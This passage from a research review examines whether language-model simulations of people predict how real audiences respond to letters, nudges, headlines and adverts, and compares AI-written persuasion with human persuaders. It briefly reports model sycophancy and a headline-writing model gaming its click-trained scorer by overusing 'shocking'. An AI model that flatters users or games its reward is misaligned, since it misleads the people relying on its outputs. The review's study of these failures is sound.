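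These ratios compare changes over time, not treatment effects. Every group received some kind of persuasion, so there is no control group to measure how much the answers would have shifted anyway. The paper does allow a rough estimate of how much better the non-adaptive chat worked than the fixed text. On the seven-point consumption scale, the difference was 0.24 for all three kinds of participant together and 0.066 for people alone. If the combined figure weights each kind by its number of participants, the difference for the artificial participants was about 0.32, and the ratio of the human difference to the artificial one is about 0.2. The human figure is barely significant and is one of many that Doudkin and colleagues tested, so the true ratio could easily be zero.

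Doudkin and colleagues had chosen the four strategies by running 15,000 simulated interactions with seven strategies and keeping the four with the best results. Social norms, which did so well with simulated farmers, were not among them. The experiment is therefore a rare case of researchers choosing messages on a simulated audience and then testing them on people, who hardly responded.

The simulation also ranked the four winning strategies incorrectly. Across the four, the correlation between synthetic and human support for climate policy after the conversation was −0.91. With only four strategies, this could be chance (p = 0.09), especially since the strategies had almost no effect on people.

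### Defaults and suggestions

Models can also overreact to nudges that contain no argument. In Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, eight models played a game other researchers had designed to study nudges in people. The player chooses between baskets of hidden prizes and can spend points to look inside them. In some rounds, the game first offers one basket as the default.

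People ended up with that basket in 51 percent of rounds without the nudge and 88 percent with it, an effect of 37 points. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it about as often as people did without the nudge, and every time with it. The effect on these models was about 49 points, so the human-to-simulated ratio is roughly 0.76. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 33 to 99 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.56. These ratios look moderate partly because people given the nudge were already close to the maximum, which left the models little room to overshoot. A model would have much more room with a letter that starts from 20 percent sign-up.

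Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were exceptions. With the nudge, they chose the default basket 89 to 91 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from people. But without examples of human play to copy, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached its total differently from people, always turning the default down when the game first offered it and only picking the same basket later.

Suggestions produced bigger gaps between the models and people. When the game recommended a basket at the start, people took it 37 percent of the time and the models 62 to 99 percent. When the recommendation came after the player had chosen, people switched to it 34 percent of the time. Most models switched more often, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to people at 43 percent, while o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only 15 and 13 percent of the time. Adjusting o3-mini's responses downward based on the early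 suggestions would therefore have made its forecast for the late ones worse.

People were also better than the models at ignoring a bad nudge. When the game made one type of prize cheaper to inspect, people were less likely to inspect it first if it was worth little, while the models tended to do so anyway. Showing the models examples of human play made some of their choices more like people's, but they remained too sensitive to nudges.

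The models played this game without personas. A model told to play a stubborn farmer might reject a default more often, but it could then do so too often.

### Changes of belief

Two studies from 2026 tracked how each participant's opinions changed. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants read three Reddit comments, gave their view again and rated how convincing the comments were. Six language models then did the same, playing each participant in turn using that person's demographic details, personality scores and initial view.

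For five of the six models, the average final view was not significantly different from the human average, so this study did not find that models change their views far too much. The models' views changed more often than people's but by smaller amounts, while people tended either to keep their view or to change it a lot. This difference could matter for a letter. If one letter makes 20 farmers in 100 one point keener on a five-point scale and another makes 5 in 100 four points keener, the average change is the same, but the second letter might get more forms returned.

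The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. People disagreed so much that the comments' average ranks were close together, whereas the models clearly ranked some comments above others. A program that searches for the best letter would keep rewriting it to rank higher with the models, even if real farmers did not prefer the new versions.

The models needed to be given a person's opening view. When they had to invent it from the persona, they got both the opening and closing views wrong, and adding demographic and personality details did not consistently help. An agricultural office could collect opening views in a short survey, but if it is already surveying a sample of farmers, it might do better to test the letter on them directly.

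In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models the profiles of 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings and had a chance to revise their own. Overall, the models changed their ratings more than people did, and most were more inclined to move towards other people's ratings. The researchers measured this inclination by correlating each change with the gap between a participant's first rating and the average of the other people's ratings. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and averaged 0.47 for the six models that answer without a separate reasoning step. Of all 12 models, only the small Qwen3-4B had a lower correlation than people, at about zero.

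The two studies' results may differ because Pohl and colleagues showed participants arguments, while Proma and colleagues showed them only what others thought, leaving them nothing else to respond to. If models are especially prone to conform, a search that tests letters on simulated farmers will tend to select letters about the neighbours, even though real farmers have responded to such letters weakly, if at all.

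### Digital twins

A digital twin is a persona with far more detail about one real person. In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) created twins by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on 1,784 people and their twins.

The twins were given hundreds of extra answers but matched people only slightly better than personas with only 14 demographic facts. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic personas and 0.08 for a prompt with no personal details. On a measure of closeness where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, the demographic personas 0.746 and random answers 0.629.

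The 0.20 figure measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people on a single question. It is high if the people who like an idea most have twins who also like it most. A simulation could reproduce these differences poorly and still rank letters well, so the 0.20 can't replace the 0.61 or 0.33 in the selection formula.

The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations. The average of n randomly chosen people is typically off by 1/√n standard deviations, so the twins did about as well as a survey of eight people (1/0.35² ≈ 8). The office might learn as much about farmers' views on field margins by phoning eight farmers chosen at random as by using twins.

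Simulated answers can be wrong on average and still give an accurate estimate of an effect. If simulated farmers are too keen by the same amount with both letters, subtracting one result from the other removes the error. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether more realistic answers give more accurate estimates, using three models and an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The similarity between simulated and human answers was only weakly related to the accuracy of the estimated effects. Choosing the model, the prompt or the target population to make the answers more realistic could make the estimates less accurate. Li found the same pattern in two more experiments with 20,785 people.

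That makes it harder to judge attempts to train better simulators. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. For experiments outside the training data, the best model's predictions were 36 percent closer to the distribution of human answers. This is a large gain in realism, but the office would need a separate test to know whether its forecasts of a letter's effect had also improved.

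### Why simulated people overreact

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's, and too little variation can exaggerate an effect on a yes-or-no choice. Suppose farmers sign up once their interest, which is normally distributed, passes a certain threshold, and 20 percent are already past it. A letter that raises everyone's interest by a tenth of a standard deviation brings sign-up to 22.9 percent. If simulated farmers also start at 20 percent but vary only a third as much, many more of them are just below the threshold, and the same rise in interest brings sign-up to 29.4 percent. The effect is 2.9 points on people and 9.4 in simulation, a ratio of 0.31, even though the letter raises each farmer's interest by the same amount in both cases.

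However, low variation does not inflate the average of a rating or an amount, so it can't by itself explain the results of Doudkin and colleagues. They suspect social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. They asked participants before and after the conversation how much single-use plastic they used. Habits don't change during a short conversation, and the human participants' answers stayed the same. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated participants' score fell by 0.21 and the synthetic participants' by 0.17.

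Cherep and colleagues name a related possible cause, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to give users the answers they seem to want. Models can learn this in training when people rate agreeable answers more highly. A sycophantic model simulating a farmer would agree to almost any request in a letter. The office could check for this by sending its simulated farmers an equally polite letter with a pointless request, such as painting their gateposts blue. If sign-up for that also rises by 10 points, the original gain is very weak evidence that the first letter would persuade real farmers.

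Cues to the study's purpose may also affect a model's answers. If a prompt contains a persona, an appeal to protect wild plants and a question about wild plants, the hoped-for answer is obvious. People can notice these cues too, but someone hurrying through a paid survey may not. Hiding the key question among a dozen unrelated ones would make the purpose harder to infer. If the simulated effect then shrank, the cues probably contributed to it.

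The model's full attention must matter a good deal for mail, but it can't be the main reason for the gap in the climate experiment, because Doudkin and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or rushed through the survey, and the rest still hardly changed their responses.

These causes need different corrections. Subtracting the effect of the gatepost letter, for example, would remove some of the sycophancy but would not account for farmers who skim. A single discount would correct for all the causes only if they contributed in the same proportions for every letter.

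### Whether newer models do better

The factor of two comes from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found high correlations with prominent open-weight models, so the ability to distinguish strong effects from weak ones does not depend on one company's system. In the nudge game, two of the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, responded to defaults most like people did, but GPT-4o and o3-mini took the default every time.

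Of these comparisons, the study by Pohl and colleagues uses the most recent models. The table shows the average gap, on a five-point scale, between a person's final view and the model's prediction of it.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 |

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, but otherwise neither size nor general ability predicted performance well. A lightweight Gemini model did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and the fairly small Qwen3-32B matched GPT-5.2. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* likewise found little difference between small open models and GPT-4o.

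Stronger models released since then may simulate people better, but they may also be better at inferring a study's purpose, which would increase the error. An office that switches to a new model would therefore have to measure the ratio again on people.

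## Simulated clicks compared with recorded clicks

Survey studies compare simulated answers with human answers, but the agricultural office wants to know what farmers will do. The largest public records of how people act on two versions of a text come from A/B tests, in which a website shows each visitor one version at random and counts the clicks. When researchers simulated two collections of these tests, the simulated effects were several times too large in one and less than half the real size in the other.

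### Past marketing tests at an online shop

Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, simulated 67 marketing tests that a large online shop had already run. The tests compared versions of an advert's text, images or layout. For each test, they created 1,000 simulated customers, each based on the profile of a real customer in the test, and had a general-purpose model decide whether each simulated customer would click.

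Hut and Masoero think the simulated effects were too large because the model reacts more decisively to small differences than shoppers do when little is at stake.

Exaggerated effects also lead to bad decisions. Hut and Masoero sorted the tests into three groups by the probability that the new version was better: harmful (below 0.33), inconclusive (0.33 to 0.66) and worth launching (above 0.66). The simulation put 41 percent of tests in the same group as the real results did, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The standard error is 6 points, so this is not clearly better than chance. About a third of the real tests were inconclusive, and a simulation that exaggerates effects will seldom classify a test that way.

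The COLM 2026 proceedings version of the paper treats the 70 percent agreement on direction as a directional signal, but in a revised version Hut and Masoero no longer consider it clear evidence of one. They compared the agreement with simple guessing and with a rerun of the real tests, and also scored how closely the simulated probability of a positive effect matched the real one. The simulation scored 0.70, while answering "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.75.

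Showing each simulated customer both versions, in random order, cut the standard error by a factor of 2.4, about as much as using six times as many simulated customers would. Agreement on direction rose from 65 to 70 percent, and agreement on the decision from 33 to 41 percent. This method reduces the subsampling error but not the approximation error, which causes the exaggeration.

### What calibration corrects

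To reduce the approximation error, Hut and Masoero used clicks from before each test, when every customer still saw the old advert. They hid those clicks from the model, had it predict them, and fitted a curve that converts predicted click rates into actual ones. They then simulated the test and used the curve to adjust the results for both adverts.

Suppose customers with a predicted click rate of 20 percent really click 2 percent of the time, and those with a predicted rate of 30 percent really click 3 percent of the time. If a new advert raises a customer's predicted rate from 20 to 30 percent, the corrected effect is 1 percentage point instead of 10.

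On 16 of the tests, this cut the squared error about 77-fold, after allowing for noise in the real results, so the typical error fell by a factof about nine (the square root of 77). Forecasting no effect for every advert might have come close to that improvement. For example, if the original errors were nine times as large as the true effects, forecasting zero every time would have cut the squared error 81-fold. Hut and Masoero don't make this comparison, so the 77-fold improvement doesn't show that the corrected simulation can distinguish good adverts from useless ones.

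Like dividing by a single number, this kind of calibration does little to change the ranking of the adverts. The curve always rises, so the advert with the higher predicted rate for a given customer still has the higher rate after correction. Two adverts could swap ranks when the corrected rates are averaged over all customers, but this should be rare.

The method also assumes that differences in simulated clicks translate into recorded clicks in the same way whether they are between customers or between adverts. Hut and Masoero fitted the curve to a period with no new advert, so it reflects only differences between customers. A frequent shopper may click more than an occasional one for reasons unrelated to wording. If the model predicts differences between customers accurately but exaggerates the effect of wording, the corrected effect will still be too large.

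An office could try the same method without a new mailing if it has records of which farmers joined earlier schemes. That should give it a more realistic control rate than the 20 percent it assumed, but it would still have to guess who will read the letter. Hut and Masoero did not have to guess because they simulated past tests and knew which customers had taken part.

### A public archive of headline tests

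The other collection comes from Upworthy, an American website known for headlines designed to attract clicks. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results of 32,487 tests that the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, a test usually compared four or five packages, each made up of a headline and an image. Upworthy showed each visitor one package at random and recorded how often people saw and clicked on each package.

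Some of these tests were probably not random. *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reports a likely fault that affected tests between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The site chose packages at random, but a cache, which stores copies of pages so that they load faster, seems to have served the same package to everyone for a while before switching to another. If one headline ran in the morning and another in the evening, the time of day could explain a difference in clicks. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 percent of the archive, and the archive's creators advise researchers who study cause and effect to leave out the whole period.

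Even the sound tests are noisy. Headlines typically had a click rate of about 1 percent, and the median headline in the tests that Persson and colleagues used had 3,178 views, so the difference between two headlines' click rates has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. If one headline has a click rate of 1 percent, the other needs about 1.5 percent for a single test to reliably separate them. Researchers therefore either average over many tests or keep only those with a clear winner.

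### A simulation that understated the effect

Persson and colleagues used the first approach to measure the effect of question headlines. The model's simulated effect was only 39 percent of the real one, a human-to-simulated ratio of about 2.6, so a forecaster should have increased the simulated effect instead of discounting it. Multiplying it by the nudge ratio of 0.16 would have given a drop of 0.007 percentage points, about one sixteenth of the real drop.

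The 39 percent figure is rough, with a 95 percent interval of about 13 to 65 percent if the errors in the two effects are independent. It also describes one feature of headlines and doesn't measure how well the model predicted individual tests.

Persson and colleagues then used recorded clicks to correct the predictions in three ways. They applied each correction only to tests they had not used to fit it.

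| Estimate | Effect on click rate, in percentage points | Share of human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded clicks | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Corrected with a straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Corrected with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Corrected with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two methods combine many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. Their remaining gap is within sampling error, but about a third of the effect is still missing, and the gap might well be significant with more tests.

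The models' predictions in the two studies may have erred in opposite directions because the tasks differed. Hut and Masoero's model played a particular customer who either clicks or doesn't. Persson and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the click rate of a typical Upworthy reader, in hundredths of a percent. Because such rates are low, a model estimating them may give answers that are close together, whereas a model playing a customer has to choose between clicking and not clicking. The studies also used different models, texts and readers, so the task may not be the whole explanation. Either way, an office that changed its prompt from "Would you sign up?" to "What share of farmers would sign up?" would need a new ratio.

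Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a post about the study on the company's engineering blog, describes Upworthy as close to an ideal case for simulation because the texts are short and similar, and models are trained on a lot of writing about what makes headlines attractive. According to the post, nobody can check in advance whether a correction will hold for a new kind of message, and it may fail when the provider updates the model. An agricultural office has both problems, since it has few past letters to learn from and may have to use a different model each year.

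### Ten personas and one generic reader

Simulated farmers are usually given personas, but personas made predictions worse for Upworthy headlines. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) covers 190 headline tests with a clear winner. In one version, ten personas inspired by American social media users of the time each scored every headline three times for how likely a reader was to click. In the other, a generic reader scored every headline 30 times. The table shows how often the top-scoring headline was the real winner in the 188 tests with complete scores.

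| Model | Ten personas | Generic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

The personas did no better than chance at ranking all the headlines. Their rank correlation with the real click rates was 0.08 for Gemini and 0.09 for GPT-4.1, and neither differs significantly from zero. The generic reader's correlation was about 0.34 with both models.

Maiorano's main analysis included tests from the period with the fault. Without those tests, the generic reader still picked the winner more often than the personas did, by 11 percentage points with Gemini and 22 with GPT-4.1, but its advantage in ordering all the headlines was no longer significant with Gemini. In a less controlled comparison using Reddit posts, the personas did better than the generic reader. A more detailed audience is therefore not necessarily more accurate, but personas may not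 always hurt, and a different panel might have done better on Upworthy. The office should score its letters with and without personas and check both sets of scores against the results of an earlier mailing.

### Asking a model and training it on clicks

Jung and An compared asking a model about headlines with training the same model on recorded clicks. They used tests from before October 2014 for training and later ones for evaluation, leaving out the faulty period. In training, they gave the model the headlines that Upworthy had tested for an article and adjusted it until its preferences matched each headline's share of the clicks. They evaluated it on 2,892 pairs of headlines with the same article and image, where random guessing would be right half the time.

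| Method | Winners picked |
|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
| Simple statistical classifier, trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

The smallest trained model beat Opus 5.5 by 11 percentage points. More elaborate prompting helped little. On a sample of 600 pairs, Opus 5.5 reached 73.7 percent when it reasoned at length and took the majority of five votes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 71.2 percent on the full set when shown the ten most similar training pairs and their results.

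The wording of the question also affected accuracy. In a separate run on 2,292 of the pairs, Sonnet 5.5 was right 68.0 percent of the time when asked to predict which headline got more clicks, and 65.5 percent when asked to choose as a reader. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 dropped from 61.4 to 51.1 percent. An office using an untrained model would probably get better results by asking it to predict farmers' responses than by asking it to respond as a farmer.

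All these percentages are higher than they would be for ordinary rewrites, because Jung and An chose pairs whose click rates clearly differed. About a third of the later tests had no such pair. The comparison between methods is still fair, because the main evaluation tested every method on the same pairs.

What the models learned seems to have lasted. A classifier trained only on tests from before the fault began lost 3.3 percentage points on headlines from 2015, even though Facebook had acted against clickbait in between. Training on an equally small random sample of recent tests led to a loss of 1.9 points, so most of the 3.3-point loss came from having less data. Effect sizes may be less stable than rankings. In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of projecting effects in the Upworthy archive to a later date, and the more precise one was systematically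 biased.

Training on behaviour did not always help. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat Sonnet by 68 to 59 percent at predicting likes on 200 new short videos when both were given only the titles. At predicting which news articles people would click, the two were about equal (38.1 and 38.6 percent) once both were given each reader's earlier clicks. Neither did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video. Jung and An conclude that training helps where the text determines much of the response. A farmer's decision may depend more on soil, debt and contract terms, in which case even a model trained on thousands of letters would miss much of what drives it.

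Optimising for recorded clicks can still go wrong, but it is based on what readers did. A search that used the untrained 8-billion-parameter model as its audience would produce more of the question headlines that lose clicks. The trained version had learned that these headlines get fewer clicks, so it would steer the search away from them.

### When a score can replace a live test

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks how good an automatic score must be before a company can skip the live test. Under his rule, the company launches a change if, given its score, the chance that it fails to help is below a set limit. The company drops a change if the chance that it helps is below the same limit, and runs a live test on everything else. It must estimate these chances from past changes that have both a score and a real result.

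Even a score that predicts real effects fairly well replaces few live tests. In Schultzberg's invented example of a customer support bot, the correlation between the true effects on the score and on customers is 0.77, well above the 0.33 for simulations of field megastudies. With a limit of 5 percent, a team using his formula would launch about 7 changes in 100, drop 2 or 3 and test about 90 live. The average change in the example barely helps, so only an extreme score is enough to decide without a live test.

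Applied to real data from 183 headline changes at Upworthy, the rule selected every change for a live test. The scores predicted the effect on clicks only weakly. Both measurements were precise, so the relationship itself seems to be weak, rather than only looking weak because of noise.

Schultzberg also points out that a company can no longer check the score once it stops testing the changes it launches or drops, so he recommends testing a random sample of them. An agricultural office could do the same each year by sending a random group of farmers a few letters that the simulation rejected. If those letters did as well as the ones the simulation chose, the office would know that the simulation was no longer choosing well.

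### A live trial of text trained on clicks

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and has tested a writing model for it that was trained on recorded clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, collected past adverts that were identical except for the text and trained a scoring model to identify which had the higher click rate. They then trained the writing model, AdLlama, to produce texts with high scores. They added a length penalty because AdLlama tended to write texts that were too long.

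In a ten-week trial in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate good adverts. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 13 percent, so the true gain could be anywhere from very small to about twice the estimate.

This shows that optimising text on recorded behaviour can change what people do. But we can't calculate a human-to-simulated ratio from it, because Jiang and colleagues don't report the gain that their scoring model predicted. Better wording may not explain the whole increase in click rate. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more versions of their adverts, and Facebook's system favours versions that do well, so the extra versions could also have raised the click rate.

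The scoring model is also a kind of simulated audience, and a writing model can exploit its weaknesses. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, researchers trained a model on tested headlines in the standard way, and the share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7 to 43.7 percent. The word may have helped when few headlines used it, but readers would surely tire of it if almost half of them did. Recorded clicks can't show how readers would respond then, because the word was never that common in the data.

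It also matters that the recorded clicks come from randomised tests. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) reports that a model trained on A/B tests wrote email subject lines that got more clicks than those written by people. It warns against training on ordinary records in the same way, because the text and the response may both have changed over time. For example, if an office wrote friendlier letters in years when wheat prices were low, a model might learn that friendliness persuades farmers, when the low prices were the real reason they responded.

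### From a click to a field margin

A click takes a second and commits the reader to nothing, whereas a field margin takes up land and requires work for a season or more. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers care more about purchases than clicks, but purchases were too rare to train on.

An office that trained on clicks could choose the wrong letter. Suppose it compares a teasing letter with one that states the payment and the conditions, and each letter links to a sign-up page.

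| Letter | Open the page | Of those, sign up | Sign-ups per 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing | 8% | 2% | 16 |
| Plain | 4% | 10% | 40 |

A model trained on clicks would favour the teasing letter, although the plain one brings in two and a half times as many farmers. Training on sign-ups would avoid this mistake, but there are far too few of them. In the Swedish trial, 7,285 cards led to 32 requests for a visit. The accuracy of Jung and An's larger model fell from 86.5 to 77.8 percent when they trained it on only a quarter of their data. That quarter still held 1,884 sets of headlines, more than the number of letters any agricultural office will ever test.

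## Messages written by language models and tested on people

An office with too few past letters to train a model can still ask an existing model to write a new letter. Researchers have tested messages written by models on tens of thousands of people, mostly without first optimising them on a simulated audience. These trials show how well a model's ordinary writing works, and using simulated farmers to search for better messages is supposed to improve on that baseline.

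### Single messages

*LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues* reports three experiments from late 2022 in which Bai, Voelkel and colleagues asked 4,829 Americans how much they supported a policy, showed them a short text and asked again. The policies ranged from a public smoking ban to an assault weapons ban. According to Stanford Sociology's summary, messages written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 typically raised support by 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with an unrelated text. Messages by ordinary people did about as well. In some conditions, people picked the model's messages from a larger set, and this selection by human judgement was the only optimisation.

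Those models are now very old. Noels and colleagues cite a later, larger experiment in which one message written by a model moved attitudes by about 6 points.

An average rise of 3 points on a scale of support doesn't mean 3 more sign-ups per 100 farmers, because it doesn't show whether anyone's decision changed.

Ratings are an even less direct measure of behaviour. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence* (2025), people generally rated vaccine messages higher after ChatGPT had rewritten them, but the study did not measure whether more people got vaccinated. The rewritten messages were more enthusiastic, with more exclamation marks and phrases such as "Don't wait!".

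Two studies of single texts measured behaviour, with different results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) describes two experiments in which participants read six charity appeals and could give away part of a 10-cent bonus. GPT-4.5's appeals did better than those by human writers, who were behavioural scientists in one experiment and paid members of the public in the other. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues used data on 1.5 million petitions from the petition site Change.org. They found that giving users an AI writing tool changed the petitions but not their outcomes.

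The setting may explain the difference. In the charity experiments, every appeal had a paid reader, whereas a petition has no guaranteed readers, and its success may depend more on the cause and on who shares it than on how it is written. A posted letter is somewhere in between, because the office chooses the recipients but can't ensure that they read it.

### Early signs of publication bias

If the effects in this literature are inflated as they were in nudge studies, even the results from tests on people should be adjusted downward. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is the best source so far. It covers seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, with 12 effects and 17,422 participants. The average difference was almost zero, a standardised effect of 0.02 in the models' favour (95 percent interval −0.05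 to 0.09).

Their two checks for bias gave conflicting results. Egger's test found a significant link between effect size and standard error (p = 0.018), but trim and fill found no missing studies to add. Twelve effects are too few to establish whether there is bias, and the small studies differ from the large ones in more than size. The three largest samples, each with about 4,000 people, come from two experiments on political conversations with Claude and one on propaganda by GPT-3. Several of the smallest come from studies of health stories or personalised debates. Format or topic could therefore explain an apparent effect of sample size.

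Four of the 11 eligible studies lacked the necessary statistics, and their authors did not supply enough information when asked. Omitting these studies could matter more than anything the two tests can detect.

Researchers also have less reason to hide a null result when they compare models with human writers than when they test nudges, because it is newsworthy that a model merely equals people, while a reminder that changes nothing has failed. This reasoning doesn't extend to studies that compare a model's message with no message, and the review doesn't show whether journals favour those in which the message works.

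For that question, an effect's size relative to its standard error is a better guide. The largest experiments on conversation, described below, have effects more than ten standard errors from zero, so selecting for statistical significance could hardly inflate them. The small trials, including the best one on AI-written nudges, are much more vulnerable to this inflation. Researchers can also choose a topic on which opinions change easily, and adding participants doesn't correct for that.

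### Energy advice in a survey and in student rooms

A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing tested AI-written conservation advice twice, first by asking students what they would do and then by reading their meters.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected 1,416 valid survey responses for *Potential of large language model-powered nudges*. One group saw no nudge. A second saw a sample weekly report on electricity and water use, with comparisons to past use and to other students. A third saw the same report with a language model's suggestions for saving more. Average intention to conserve, on a five-point scale, was 3.63 with no nudge, 3.79 with the report alone and 3.93 with the report and suggestions.

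The examples did not use the students' own data. The question was also worded differently, with the first group answering with the university's current policies in mind and the others imagining that they received the information every week. The comparison between the two kinds of report is cleaner, and in it the advice added 0.14 points. The paper describes this as amplifying the ordinary nudge by 88.6 percent, but the percentage is large only because the ordinary nudge had added so little.

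In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 233 students to receive one of three kinds of weekly message. The field trial ran for five weeks in the winter of 2024 to 2025, after four weeks of baseline measurement. The comparison group got a link to a text report on their consumption. A second group got the report as an image in the chat. The third got the image together with personal suggestions, everyday situations in which to apply them, and estimates of the savings. Every group got feedback, so the trial measures what the advice added to a nudge.

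Students who got the advice used 32.4 percent less electricity than at baseline, compared with 14.1 percent for those who got the text report and 16.0 percent for those who got the image. Hot water savings were 14.1, 4.3 and 11.5 percent, respectively. The intervals below are approximate and were calculated from the reported p-values.

| Advice compared with | Extra daily saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
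| Text report, electricity | 0.56 kWh per room | 0.11 to 1.01 |
| Image report, electricity | 0.49 kWh per room | 0.07 to 0.91 |
| Text report, hot water | 3.6 litres per person | −0.5 to 7.7 |
| Image report, hot water | 1.0 litre per person | −3.0 to 5.0 |

The image report is the fairer comparison because it lacks only the advice. The advice cut electricity use by about 19 percent relative to that report, but the estimate for hot water is too uncertain to show an effect. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that switching off a light is easier than taking a shorter shower.

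Cutting electricity use by a fifth is a large effect for a few extra paragraphs, and the significance filter may have inflated it. If the advice really saved 0.28 kWh compared with the text report, half the measured amount, a trial this precise would find a significant saving only about 23 percent of the time. Those significant results would average 0.58 kWh, almost exactly the saving reported. The trial is therefore good evidence that the advice helps, but it doesn't reliably show how much. The electricity analysis also left out 64 of the 233 students, mostly because their readings were missing or implausible, though the losses were similar across groups.

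The system chose suggestions for feasibility, relevance and expected savings, without any optimisation on simulated students, and updated them each week with the student's latest consumption and replies. Unlike the agricultural office's letter, it therefore had repeated contact with one person's actual behaviour. The service cost about $8 per student and saved about $2 in utility bills, although model prices have fallen since.

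We can't express the field result as a fraction of the survey result, because the survey measured intention in points and the field trial measured energy use in kilowatt-hours. Still, few people would have predicted a 19 percent saving from a 0.14-point gain in intention. The effect did not shrink in the usual way between survey and field, probably because the survey used one invented example and the field trial used five messages about the student's own room. By contrast, Li, Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which conversations with a chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate their children against HPV. The gain had disappeared after 45 days, and reported vaccination did not rise.

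### Conversations against expert persuaders

Conversation has produced much larger effects than single messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

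The models raised agreement by about 13 points. The table shows how the human persuaders did, in points on the same scale.

| Persuader | Effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
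| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

Speed and volume seem to account for most of the AI's lead. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent,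 so false claims appear to persuade too.

The models were instructed to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments on people. The optimisation therefore consisted of choosing a strategy using human data.

In the last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). Participants who donated chose to give up real money, although giving away a bonus received minutes earlier is much easier than giving up farmland for a year.

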